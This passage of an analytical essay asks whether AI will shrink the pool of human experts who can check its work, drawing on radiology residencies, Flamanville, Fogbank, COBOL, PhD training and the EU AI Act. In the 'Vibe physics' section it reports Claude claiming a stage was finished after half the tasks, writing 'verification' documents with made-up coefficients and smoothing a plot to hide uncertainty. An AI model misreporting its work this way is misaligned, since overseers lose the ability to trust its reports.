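It also takes five or six years to train a radiologist, so places that went unfilled in 2022 or later can't have contributed to the shortage yet. In the four Matches from 2018 to 2021, programmes offered 4,501 places and 80 went unfilled. Even if Hinton's prediction caused all 80 vacancies, and nobody took those places afterwards, the missing radiologists would account for less than 2 percent of the openings on the job board in March 2026.

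A shortage of residency places seems to have limited the supply of radiologists much more than a shortage of willing students did. KevinMD's *Addressing the physician shortage* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that a 1996 cap on Medicare's residency funding has severely restricted the money for new places. *Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) describes how such caps ration entry, especially into high-paying specialties. Places in diagnostic radiology grew by 12 percent from 2018 to 2025, about half as fast as caseloads. This counts against the argument that higher pay will attract enough experts, because radiologists' pay is already very high and many students want to enter the field, but hospitals can't easily open more places.

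The queue of applicants also explains how the surveys and the Match can both be right. If a sixth of the 2025 applicants had not applied, there would still have been about 1.5 for each place. Judging by 2020, a few dozen places might have gone unfilled, far fewer than the 205 that would be lost if intake fell by a sixth. The counts don't show who chose not to apply, however. If AI put off some of the strongest candidates, programmes may have filled the same number of places with people who will become weaker reviewers.

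They also don't isolate the effect of forecasts. The study by Futela and colleagues is descriptive too. A causal study could compare radiology with specialties that have similar pay and hours but that nobody had predicted AI would replace.

Such a study would be especially useful for the past few years. The number of applicants to diagnostic radiology fell 15.5 percent between the 2023 and 2026 Matches, according to APDR, while the number of applicants to all residencies fell only 2 percent. Most people in the 2023 Match had applied before ChatGPT came out, so fear of AI may explain part of the fall. But radiology programmes also began letting applicants signal special interest in a limited number of programmes in 2023, which may have put off people who used to apply to radiology as a backup.

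Over the same period, the number of applicants to interventional radiology, in which doctors use images to guide needles and catheters, rose 14 percent. Students may be moving towards hands-on work, though this branch has also been adding places. It offered new graduates 70 places in 2026, up from 52 the year before (AuntMinnie, 2026).

The 2026 Match continued the recent pattern. The two branches together offered 1,478 places, 5 percent more than in 2025, to a smaller pool of applicants (Radiology Business, *Match Day 2026*, 2026). Only 156 of these were diagnostic places that start straight after medical school, and 148 of them (95 percent) were filled. Across all specialties, the fill rate was over 93 percent, according to NRMP (2026), which runs the Match.

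### Professions without a fixed number of places

Hospitals largely ignored Hinton, although some students did not. If American programmes had taken his advice in the four Matches from 2018 to 2021, the country would now have about 4,500 fewer radiologists, and that job board would list roughly twice as many openings.

A law firm or software company can follow such advice much more easily. It has no publicly funded places to fill and can stop hiring juniors the same year its managers start to believe a forecast. When applicants outnumber jobs, a moderate fall in student interest has little effect on how many juniors are hired, but every junior job an employer cuts reduces that number. Because firms have already slowed junior hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI, employers' beliefs probably matter more there than students' fears. Students' fears would matter more once firms wanted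 to hire again, if too few people had studied the subject by then.

Some people in medicine now argue for training fewer newcomers. Medical physicists oversee the safe use of radiation in scans and cancer treatment. In *AI‐assisted automation will reduce the need for medical physics trainees*, Xia asks how many trainees the field will need if AI lets each physicist do substantially more. This was one side of a published debate in August 2026, so it doesn't show that the field has cut its intake. But a profession that accepts the argument could cut its own training places, whereas students' fears of being replaced didn't reduce the number of places in radiology.

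### Stronger AI and the NEJM AI study

Hinton's forecast could also have been too early. A student who entered medical school in 2026 won't finish a radiology residency until about 2035. In a JAMA article described by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel, the technology investor Vinod Khosla and two others predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They argue that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, having a person correct it will probably make the results worse. If they are right, requiring a doctor's final read would start to harm patients, and radiologists could lose one of their main protections.

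Companies are already testing software that writes the whole report. One of them, SimonMed, reports that further training a model on more than 150,000 of its own chest X-ray exams raised the share of lung nodules the model found from 62.6 to 80.8 percent, with somewhat more false alarms.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟* gives a detailed account of a study published in the journal NEJM AI on 4 November 2026. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues examined which medical services software could perform without a body. They sorted about $45 billion of Medicare payments from 2023, covering 589,648 doctors in 56 specialties, into three groups. Physical procedures, which software can't do alone, made up 24 percent of the payments. Non-physical services that software might be able to do made up 21 percent. The other 55 percent went to evaluating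 patients and managing their care, where the effect of AI is harder to predict.

Non-physical services accounted for 96 percent of payments in diagnostic radiology and 99 percent in pathology, compared with 13 percent in ophthalmology, 10 percent in orthopaedic surgery and 7 percent in dermatology. In family medicine and internal medicine, 87 and 90 percent of payments fell into the uncertain group.

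The study did not test whether any AI system can do this work safely, and it measured shares of payments, not shares of doctors' time or jobs. Still, it weakens the argument that radiologists' jobs are safe because they have other tasks. Advising a surgeon about a scan doesn't require hands-on work either, so that task is safe only while radiologists give better advice than AI.

Students may not learn of the study's limits. Redacción Médica covered it in *Las especialidades médicas que más peligran* ("The medical specialties most in danger", 2026), although the researchers had not tried to predict how many doctors would lose their jobs. Most applicants for the March 2027 Match had already applied by then, so any effect on the number of applicants should first show up clearly in the 2028 Match.

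## Rebuilding lost expertise in nuclear construction, weapons materials and old software

American hospitals never stopped training radiologists, but other industries have let their supply of experts run out and later needed the skill again. The cost of recovering it gives a rough idea of what a profession would face if it ended up with too few people able to check AI work.

### Flamanville 3

In December 2007 the French electricity company EDF poured the first concrete for a third reactor at Flamanville, in Normandy. The reactor was an EPR, a large new design by French and German companies. EDF expected it to cost 3.3 billion euros and to enter service in June 2012. By October 2019 the expected cost had risen to 12.4 billion, and EDF did not plan to load fuel until late 2022. The reactor first sent power to the grid in December 2024.

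EDF had asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to find out what had gone wrong. After about seventy interviews, he concluded in *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019) that most of the organisations involved had lost skills. France had started work on its previous series of reactors between 1984 and 1991, and nobody in Europe launched another until Finland ordered one in late 2003. Experienced specialists retired, and those who stayed were busy maintaining existing reactors, work that did not use or preserve their construction skills.

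Welding was the worst problem. In 2010 the manufacturer, Areva, found defects in 80 percent of the welds on fittings in the reactor's lid. It found more during the first repairs and finished correcting them in 2015. Folz blames both a lack of skill at the firms and a shortage of qualified welders.

The inspectors had also lost skill. Folz writes that paperwork overwhelmed them and that they lost sight of the importance of watching manual work closely. They approved the welds on the brackets of the reactor building's main crane, which later turned out to have many defects. A new company had to make different brackets, and the project lost more than a year. Welds made on secondary-circuit pipes between 2013 and 2016 also fell short of the required quality, but EDF did not announce this until 2017. Eight of them were especially hard to repair. Between July 2018 and October 2019, while EDF and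 the safety regulator argued over what to do about them, the forecast completion date slipped by three years and the forecast cost rose by 1.5 billion euros. Flamanville had checks at every level, and Folz concludes that adding more had not guaranteed good work.

In the early 2000s, EDF wanted to build an EPR partly to keep the industry competent until the older reactors needed replacing, from about 2020. But the suppliers had little reason to rebuild a workforce for a single reactor. Some thought the hiring and investment EDF wanted were excessive, because they saw no further contracts ahead. Folz therefore recommended a stable long-term building programme as well as more training for welders. A law firm faces much the same problem if it doesn't know whether it will need human reviewers in ten years.

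### What else went wrong

EDF broke down the overrun it expected in 2015 by cause. Folz considers the breakdown imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, but instructive. The last column below combines his figures for contracts and engineering, without adjusting for small differences in price years.

| Cause | Contracts with suppliers | Design and engineering | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| More material or extra work | 35% | 27% | 33% |
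| New regulatory demands | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
| Mishaps and the costs of a first-of-its-kind reactor | 38% | 9% | 31% |

The table does not list lost skill separately. Bad welds presumably count as mishaps, and the time spent repairing them as delay. If lost skill contributed to the overrun mainly through mishaps and delay, it can explain at most about half of it.

It probably explains much less, because EDF had also barely begun the detailed engineering when it launched the project. EDF budgeted about five million hours for this work but later expected to need 22 million, and it made some 4,500 changes during the project. France had also introduced new rules for nuclear pressure equipment in December 2005, and the parties disagreed for years about what the rules required. EDF's figures leave out interest during construction, so financing played no part in the increase.

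Other official accounts are similarly cautious. In the Assemblée nationale's *Les soudures de l'EPR de Flamanville*, the French parliament's technology assessment office attributed the faulty welds only partly to lost industrial skill. The government said in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale that the project tended to show that the industry had to relearn how to make components and run such a large site.

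EDF's plan was also unrealistic from the start. It allowed 54 months from first concrete to commercial service, but French companies had needed much longer even when they were in practice. Folz gives these times from the start of construction to the loading of fuel, with forecasts from October 2019 for the two reactors that were still unfinished:

| Reactor | Construction began | Months to fuel loading |
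|---|---|---|
| Chooz B1, France | 1984 | 142 |
| Civaux 2, France | 1991 | 98 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | 2005 | 171 (forecast) |
| Flamanville 3, France | 2007 | about 180 (forecast) |
| Taishan 1, China | 2009 | 102 |
| Taishan 2, China | 2010 | 108 |

Flamanville was more than ten years late and took about seven years longer to build than Civaux 2, the last reactor France had built before it. Only the comparison with Civaux 2 can indicate lost skill, and that difference also includes the effects of Flamanville's more complicated design.

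The two reactors at Taishan are the closest thing to a control because they are also EPRs, but China had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years, so its pool of qualified welders had grown. They still took 110 and 113 months to reach commercial service instead of the planned 52, and cost about 60 percent more than budgeted. A new design can apparently double the planned construction time even for an industry that builds reactors regularly.

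At the exchange rate of October 2019, the two Taishan reactors together cost about as much as Flamanville alone. Unbroken practice was probably one reason, but Taishan had other advantages. Its builders started almost two years later and could learn from the French and Finnish mistakes. They also built two reactors side by side, had more room on the site, and kept the same senior managers throughout.

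Vogtle 3 and 4, in the American state of Georgia, have a similar history. Their owners planned to start them up in 2016 and 2017 for about 14 billion dollars. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than 30 billion. American companies had started building hardly any reactors in the previous thirty years. But Vogtle also used a new design that was unfinished when work began, and its supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. As with Flamanville, the cost of the long pause can't be separated from the cost of other problems.

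### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made it in the 1980s at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee and later dismantled the production facilities, except for a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed Fogbank again. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left by then, and that NNSA had kept few records of the process.

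NNSA recognised the risk and made a sensible plan. It would open a new plant in March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile it would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA then let most of the plan slip. The new plant, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in thirty years, opened about a year late. The contractor had underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. Work in the pilot plant stopped after 2003 for lack of money, and NNSA funded more in 2004 but did less than planned. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. NNSA's review of an earlier warhead programme described assumptions such as "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong.

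In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

Investigators eventually traced the problem to an impurity, some of which the old purification process had left behind. It slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled this. Modern cleaning removed more of the impurity, so the new Fogbank was "too pure", as Desmond (2016) wrote in Microsoft's MSDN Magazine. The team then added the right amount back and monitored it.

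Better records would not have prevented this failure, because the original staff could only have written down what they knew. Asking them might not have helped much either. The process had kept working because people repeated it with the same materials and methods, and they stopped doing so when production ended.

Of the 69 million dollar overrun, only 22 million went to solving Fogbank's production problems. NNSA spent another 23 million on developing the substitute after all, and 24 million on keeping the Pantex plant in Texas, where technicians assemble the warheads, ready to start. Some accounts give a total of 92 million because they count the substitute twice. The overrun was a little over 2 percent of NNSA's 2008 estimate for the whole W76 programme, which was about 2.9 billion dollars. The year's delay also meant that the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while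 it waited.

GAO puts much of the blame on management and notes that the new plant's late start matched the programme's delay almost exactly. A commentary published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that bad planning mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce. The two explanations are compatible, since lost knowledge made two years of relearning necessary and bad planning used up one of those years. *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (Lewis, 2009) traces a later holdup in deliveries to a component other than Fogbank, the system that arms and fires the warhead.

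NNSA did recover the skill. According to a Q&A page from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original. Its makers also understood something about the material that the original makers had not.

### Knowledge that leaves with people

Years before the trouble with Fogbank, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. Designers rely on tacit knowledge, so if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it.

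Outsiders, and even experts in a neighbouring field, can easily underestimate this part. The two researchers recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the atomic bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many for engineering work that the physicists had not expected to be difficult.

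Fogbank supports the argument about reinvention, since the new team ran into failures much like those of the original scientists. But it also shows that an organisation with money and other relevant skills can succeed at reinvention within a decade. Whether the loss of expertise is bad depends on one's goals. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that could make disarmament harder to reverse.

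Los Alamos is trying to prevent such losses. It makes training videos with people who remember how earlier work was done, because much of the information "resides only in the heads of people", as a member of the project told the laboratory's magazine. The magazine (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026) also emphasises mentoring as a way to pass on lessons that manuals and databases don't contain.

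The laboratory has also brought back veterans of other plants. *Knowledge transfer* (Bartman, 2021) describes former employees of Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made almost all the plutonium cores for American nuclear weapons until 1989. Thirty-two years later, they were helping Los Alamos prepare to make the cores again. Someone who was 30 when production stopped would have been 62 by then, so an industry can apparently consult its former experts for a few decades, but not much longer.

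### COBOL

Expertise in old software looks easier to rebuild because the program itself is a written record of what it does. Banks and governments wrote much of their payment software in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. A good deal of that software still runs, although many of the programmers who wrote it have retired. In April 2020, when unemployment claims surged during the pandemic, the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. The appeal suggests that the state was short of people who could maintain its system, but it doesn't prove that the old code was at fault. The historian Mar Hicks has argued that the failure was in the newer website in front of it.

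Even a complete program doesn't record why its programmers wrote it that way. Desmond compared this problem to Fogbank and pointed out that knowledge about a software project starts to disappear as soon as the team breaks up, and that even a large investment in documentation can't capture everything. For example, a benefits program might round every payment down because another program later adds the missing cents. A programmer who "corrected" the rounding would make the second program overpay, much as cleaner ingredients ruined Fogbank.

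IBM and other companies now sell AI tools that explain COBOL programs and rewrite them in newer languages such as Java. These tools could replace much of the knowledge lost when the original programmers retired, because a model can read millions of lines of code and does not need past experience with the system. It is still unclear how often the tools miss a rule like the one about rounding.

Rohde discusses older evidence that this kind of context causes trouble. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well took 19 percent longer with AI than without it and accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions. They reported that the models lacked tacit knowledge about the code and missed requirements to stay compatible with earlier versions. The models of 2026 are much stronger, so there is no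 reason to expect the same slowdown today. The trial also didn't involve COBOL, and its participants knew the code, whereas an agency that has lost its programmers may not notice when a suggestion breaks something.

A model translating a text can also correct errors it should have preserved, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty proof from Bastounis and colleagues. In a benefits program, an unreported correction like this would change what people are paid.

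An agency can test a translated program well if the old one still runs, by giving both the same claims and comparing the results. If a state ran two million past claims through both programs and the results differed for one in ten thousand, someone who knows the benefit rules would have 200 claims to examine, and might not need to know any COBOL. NNSA's work on Fogbank was harder because it could not run the old plant alongside the new one.

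The test doesn't cover situations that never arose in the past claims, such as a new emergency benefit. Because it uses the old program as the standard, it would also miss any error the two versions share. Still, an independent comparison on a real government system would be much more informative than a vendor's count of the lines its tool has converted. The agency should keep the old system running until the new one has passed.

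### How far the comparison with checking AI goes

In some respects, rebuilding a profession's ability to check AI work should be easier than these cases suggest. A profession that hires fewer juniors still has practising seniors who can teach. Even the permanent cut in the earlier example left 60 percent of the seniors, while NNSA had lost almost everyone who knew how to make Fogbank. Lawyers also don't need a new factory to start reviewing contracts again. These cases are well known because they went badly, so they probably overstate how hard recovery usually is.

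Expertise in checking AI work is also harder to recover because its loss is harder to notice. Bad Fogbank failed its tests, and people complain when their benefits don't arrive. But an error that a reviewer misses in an AI-drafted contract may go unnoticed for years, so a profession might not realise it has anything to rebuild. The crane brackets at Flamanville are the closest parallel, because the people responsible for finding the defects had approved the welds.

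NNSA was also trying to recreate a material it had made before, so it knew what the result should be. Reviewers of AI work would have to learn to catch errors from systems that keep changing while the reviewers are training. A lawyer who spent six years learning to spot the mistakes of 2026 models might find that 2032 models make different ones, though a good understanding of contracts should help with both.

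These cases do not prove that keeping experts in practice is cheaper than rebuilding their skill later. NNSA spent slightly more to keep Pantex ready for a year than to solve Fogbank's production problems, although the 24 million dollars for Pantex covered the whole plant, not just its technicians' skills. A hospital or law firm would have to estimate both costs for its own work, and also count the harm from errors nobody catches while new reviewers are still learning. Neither GAO's figure nor EDF's includes that harm.

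## Doctoral students when AI does the research work

Scientists learn to judge research by doing it, mostly as doctoral students. A student in a physics group writes code, runs simulations and drafts papers, while a professor chooses the direction and corrects mistakes. Some of these students later referee papers, sit on grant panels and supervise their own students. If professors give this work to AI, they may get results sooner, but science could end up with too few people who can tell whether the results are right.

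Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, counted about 226,000 people who completed US doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2019 and May 2026, or roughly 30,000 a year. If each doctorate takes five years, about 150,000 future graduates are in training at any time. Research grants often pay for these students, and Hogg (2026), in *Why do we do astrophysics?*, notes that the grant proposals explicitly promise results from their work. Karamanis (2026), in *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, says that most doctoral students leave academia within a few years of finishing, but he gives no figure.

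A grant of this kind pays for both a piece of research and a scientist's training, but AI may let a professor use it to get the research done without training anyone.

### Agents without a supervisor

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents answer research questions that have no automatic test of success, a job that usually takes researchers months. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra credit for computing. The original authors, who knew the questions extremely well, then graded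 the agents' papers as conference referees would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

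Even so, the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dropped them after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work, which one of the authors called "a huge leap".

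The agents' handling of criticism is more relevant to the supply of reviewers. Each agent could send drafts to an AI referee, which did not accept any of them in fifteen rounds of revision. The referee found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. The agents added caveats and kept the same flawed design. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer's favorable comments on their early drafts. An experienced scientist given the referee's list would probably have known which faults were fatal.

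Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI referee recognises poor work or simply rejects everything, because both papers were bad. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. Still, two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better. The 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October suggest that AI gets much further when someone has already stated the problem precisely.

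### A physicist in place of a grader

AI does better when an expert supervises it. In *Vibe physics*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation he would normally give to a second-year doctoral student. The task was to correct a prediction about the debris from particle collisions at a point where the usual approximations fail. Schwartz picked it because he was confident he could do it himself and check every step. He gave Claude only written instructions and did not edit any files.

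Claude wrote a professional-looking draft in three days, and after two weeks and 110 drafts Schwartz had a paper he was proud of. He estimates the project would have taken him one to two years with a student, or three to five months alone.

By that estimate, Schwartz would have finished the project sooner without a student even before AI, although a student might have saved him some working hours. Professors who give such projects to second-year students already accept slower progress in order to train someone. AI makes the difference in time larger, because a project that takes a student one or two years can now be done in two weeks.

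The errors Schwartz caught needed very different amounts of expertise:

| What Claude did | What it took to catch |
|---|---|
| Announced that a stage was finished after 7 of its 14 tasks | Counting the tasks |
| Wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper | Comparing the documents with the paper |
| Left a source of uncertainty out of a plot and smoothed the curve | Knowing what such a plot should include, and distrusting one that looked too good |
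| Mishandled a standard subtraction, as GPT and Gemini also did | Going through the calculation himself after all three models had checked it |
| Copied the central formula from a different physical system without adapting it | Hours of work by a specialist, who missed the error at first |

A careful first-year student could have caught the first two errors. The last one mattered most, because the rest of the paper depended on that formula. Once Schwartz told Claude which part was wrong, it derived the missing piece and corrected the formula. Claude also ran the field's standard cross-checks in about five minutes each, where a student who didn't know how to do them might need two weeks. But Schwartz had to tell it which checks to run.

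Karamanis, a cosmologist at Berkeley, concludes that in this project "the supervision is the physics". He argues that Schwartz recognised a suspicious logarithm because of years spent working out similar terms by hand. This is plausible, but as with the experienced radiologists, Schwartz's account doesn't show how much was due to practice and how much to teaching and ability. Schwartz calls the grunt work he delegated "one of the main mechanisms by which grad students learn", and says he was relieved to be rid of it.

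Other scientists report similar time savings. In Mint's *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research*, the computer security researcher Toby Murray estimates that six weeks of work with AI produced what might have taken a doctoral student at least a year. He checked the definitions and programs himself and used a conventional proof checker to test the logic. He thinks he learned as much as he would have with a student, so what was lost was the training a student would have received. *Thoughts on AI in academia* describes another researcher's trial, in which each output was equivalent to one to two months of a graduate student's work, though the models took shortcuts and none of the solutions was especially creative.

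AI also fails at some problems while appearing to succeed. *The Last Astronomers* (Sokol, 2026) reports that Cecilia Garraffo, who leads an AI group at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, asked Claude to solve the equations of an alternative theory of gravity for a rotating black hole. Claude wrote an impressive-looking paper, but she found that it only restated existing ideas in a complicated way. She had worked on such theories early in her career. A student without that experience might have sent the paper to a journal.

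### Whether to keep taking students

Ariel Rosenfeld argued for using AI instead of students in a Science essay, "Why I may 'hire' AI instead of a graduate student". His main point is that students are invaluable in the long run, but "their value emerges slowly, whereas AI delivers immediate returns" (quoted in *When Speed Becomes the Enemy of Knowledge*, 2026, a blog post that disagrees with him).

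Firms face the same difficulty in Garicano and Rayo's model once AI outperforms a novice. Schwartz thinks AI reached the level of a first-year student in August 2025 and a second-year student that December, and he expects it to match a new PhD or a postdoc by around March 2027. If he is right, students will soon have little labour to offer at any point in their doctorates. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* (2026) concludes that involving students would become an act of mentorship, which professors would have to choose even though it slows them down.

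Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, rejects the idea that students are there to supply labour. He began thinking about the question after a visiting speaker told an audience of mostly graduate students that science no longer needed them, while an AI system produced whole papers on the screen behind him. One of the students, Matthew Daunt, told Hogg "I'm not cattle" when they met straight afterwards.

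Hogg argues that people are always the purpose of research and never merely a means to it, so a professor should give a student work only if the student benefits from doing it. Whether AI can do a task "better than a graduate student" is therefore irrelevant. He considers the most generous reading of that phrase, which likens AI to a calculator that beats a seventh grader at long division, but rejects the comparison because doctoral students should be writing code, reading papers and plotting results.

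Hogg's argument is strongest in a field like his own. Nobody's health depends on knowing the age of the universe, so a slower answer does little harm. He accepts that there is room for debate where research helps patients. A cancer laboratory that turned down a faster method for its students' sake would have to explain that decision to people who are ill now. It could still justify taking students, but mainly on the grounds that in ten years it will need people who can judge AI's results.

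Even in astrophysics, some people care more about getting answers than about humans finding them. Garraffo told Sokol that it would be narcissistic to hide the truth so that people can feel they discovered it. She would like AI to solve the hard equations while people choose the questions and interpret the results. That division of work may not last, since Schwartz and another speaker at an event reported by Physics World predicted that AI might learn to ask good questions within the next decade.

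*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026), a reply to Hogg, blames much of the alarm on people who equate astrophysics with writing papers. Karamanis would probably agree, but he points out that universities judge scientists by their papers. He imagines two first-year students, Alice and Bob, who each spend a year on a well-defined project. Alice reads the papers with a pencil in hand, gets stuck and debugs her own code. Bob has an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the article. Each publishes one solid paper and their supervisor notices no difference, but without the agent Bob is "still a first-year student who hasn't started yet".

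Karamanis thinks the difference between Alice and Bob can't be counted. A department could measure some of it, though, by asking both students to find errors planted in an unfamiliar analysis, without using AI. The experiments on learning with AI suggest that Alice would do better on average, and that Bob's result would depend a good deal on whether he had questioned the agent or just accepted its work.

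Many students already work a little like Bob. Gross and colleagues ran the abstracts of the American dissertations through an AI detector, and checked on a sample of full texts that the abstracts were a good guide to the whole dissertation. They found no AI writing before 2023 but found it in 29 percent of dissertations in 2026, when fewer than 5 percent disclosed any use of AI. Within the same programme and cohort, graduates with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry.

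This could mean that students who delegate their writing become weaker researchers, or equally that students who already plan to leave see less reason to work hard on a dissertation few people will read. The data don't include a test of anyone's ability to judge research, and writing is only part of a student's work. A student who did every experiment themselves and let AI polish the text may have lost very little skill.

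A more hopeful view is that AI gets students to real problems sooner. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026) describes a graduate course on galaxies at the University of Arizona in autumn 2025, which had students use language models to find a potentially publishable project and complete it within a semester. Doctorates there usually take five to six years, so a student who tries out several questions in the first two years could choose a thesis topic with much more experience. The course's organisers say the models lack scientific taste, the judgement about which problems are interesting and tractable. Choosing several projects and seeing how they turn out might be a good way for students to develop that judgement.

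Isola (2026), in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, tells his students at MIT that important problems are becoming easier to solve, but he expects that becoming an expert will take about as many hours as it always has. If both are true, students will work on hard problems years before they can tell whether AI has solved them correctly, and will need closer supervision until then. Chu (2026), in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever*, expects governments and companies to value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them. That would give students a reason to do a doctorate, but professors would still need the money and patience to train them.

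Hardly anyone in this dispute wants to keep AI away from students altogether. Hogg opposes a ban, and Karamanis uses agents himself. He says his colleagues use them well because they "came to the tools after the training". In practice, people disagree about how much of the work a student should do by hand first, and nobody has followed students for long enough to find out.

### Admissions and research funding

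Some disciplines have reduced or paused doctoral admissions. Data & Society attributes this to uncertainty about funding and gives no counts. Sokol describes sharp cuts to American science funding and threats to the visas of foreign students. Ethan Vishniac, the editor of the American Astronomical Society's journals, told him that the situation for young scientists was "nightmarish". Funding is therefore more likely than AI to be the main cause of a fall in American admissions in 2025 or 2026, and such a fall is not in itself evidence that professors are replacing students with AI.

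Total admissions can't separate the effect of lost funding from that of AI, because a professor who has lost a grant and one who prefers AI both take no students. Counting how many professors who still have money for a student choose not to hire one would be more informative. Another test would compare fields that lost similar amounts of funding. Schwartz advises students to consider experimental science because AI can't tighten a bolt inside a vacuum chamber, so if AI is an important cause, theory groups should be shrinking faster than laboratory groups.

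The two causes may also reinforce each other. Both agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested used less than half of their $3,000 budget, far less than it costs to employ a student for a year. A professor whose grant has been cut has more reason to try an agent instead. If funding recovers in 2028, some professors will have got used to working without students and may spend the money on something else.

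### Who will referee the papers

Meanwhile, there is more research to judge. Requarth's *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026) cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who adopt AI tools publish three times as many papers as others. AI may not explain the whole difference, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science.

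Vishniac says that submissions to his journals have surged since language models became popular, which makes referees harder to find. Submissions from established astronomers have mostly levelled off, but those from people outside the field keep rising. He suspects that some of the authors he writes to are AI agents. Journals may respond with what he calls "pretty much arbitrary gatekeeping", which would be hardest on newcomers with good work and no reputation. Funders expect the same problem. Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* quotes a warning that the cost of producing one more application is falling to zero.

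AI conferences were short of good referees well before this. NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. Kirgis and colleagues say that fast growth has left many papers with referees who are inexperienced or don't know the subject.

Records from ICLR, another large AI conference, show that area chairs, who weigh conflicting reports and help decide which papers get in, are harder to add than referees. Gan and Gan report that submissions rose 59.8 percent between 2024 and 2025. The number of referees more than doubled that year, when the conference began requiring authors to review, so submissions per referee fell by at least a fifth. The rule did not cover area chairs. Their number rose by only 31.9 percent, and the load on each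 went from 11.6 to 14.1 submissions. NeurIPS had a similar pattern.

A conference can double its referees in a year by requiring authors to review, but it can't produce area chairs that way. Area chairs have to recognise which of a referee's complaints is fatal, and the agents with their AI referee couldn't do that. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish in about 2031, and will probably need several more years of research before becoming an area chair.

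## Laws that require a competent human reviewer

ICLR got more referees by requiring authors to review. Several governments have also required people to check AI where a decision affects someone's health, job or rights. These laws create demand for competent reviewers but mostly rely on employers, universities and licensing bodies to supply them.

### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control, and AI in products covered by Annex I that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. A law firm's drafting tool or a company's coding assistant is generally in neither group, so the Act doesn't require anyone to review the contracts or code these tools produce.

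Article 14 sets duties for the provider, the company that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do so effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, because a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong suggestion.

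Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission's *Article 26*). It doesn't define competence, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. A bank could give the job to a loan officer with twenty years' experience or to a graduate who has taken a two-day course, and argue that either is competent. An article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

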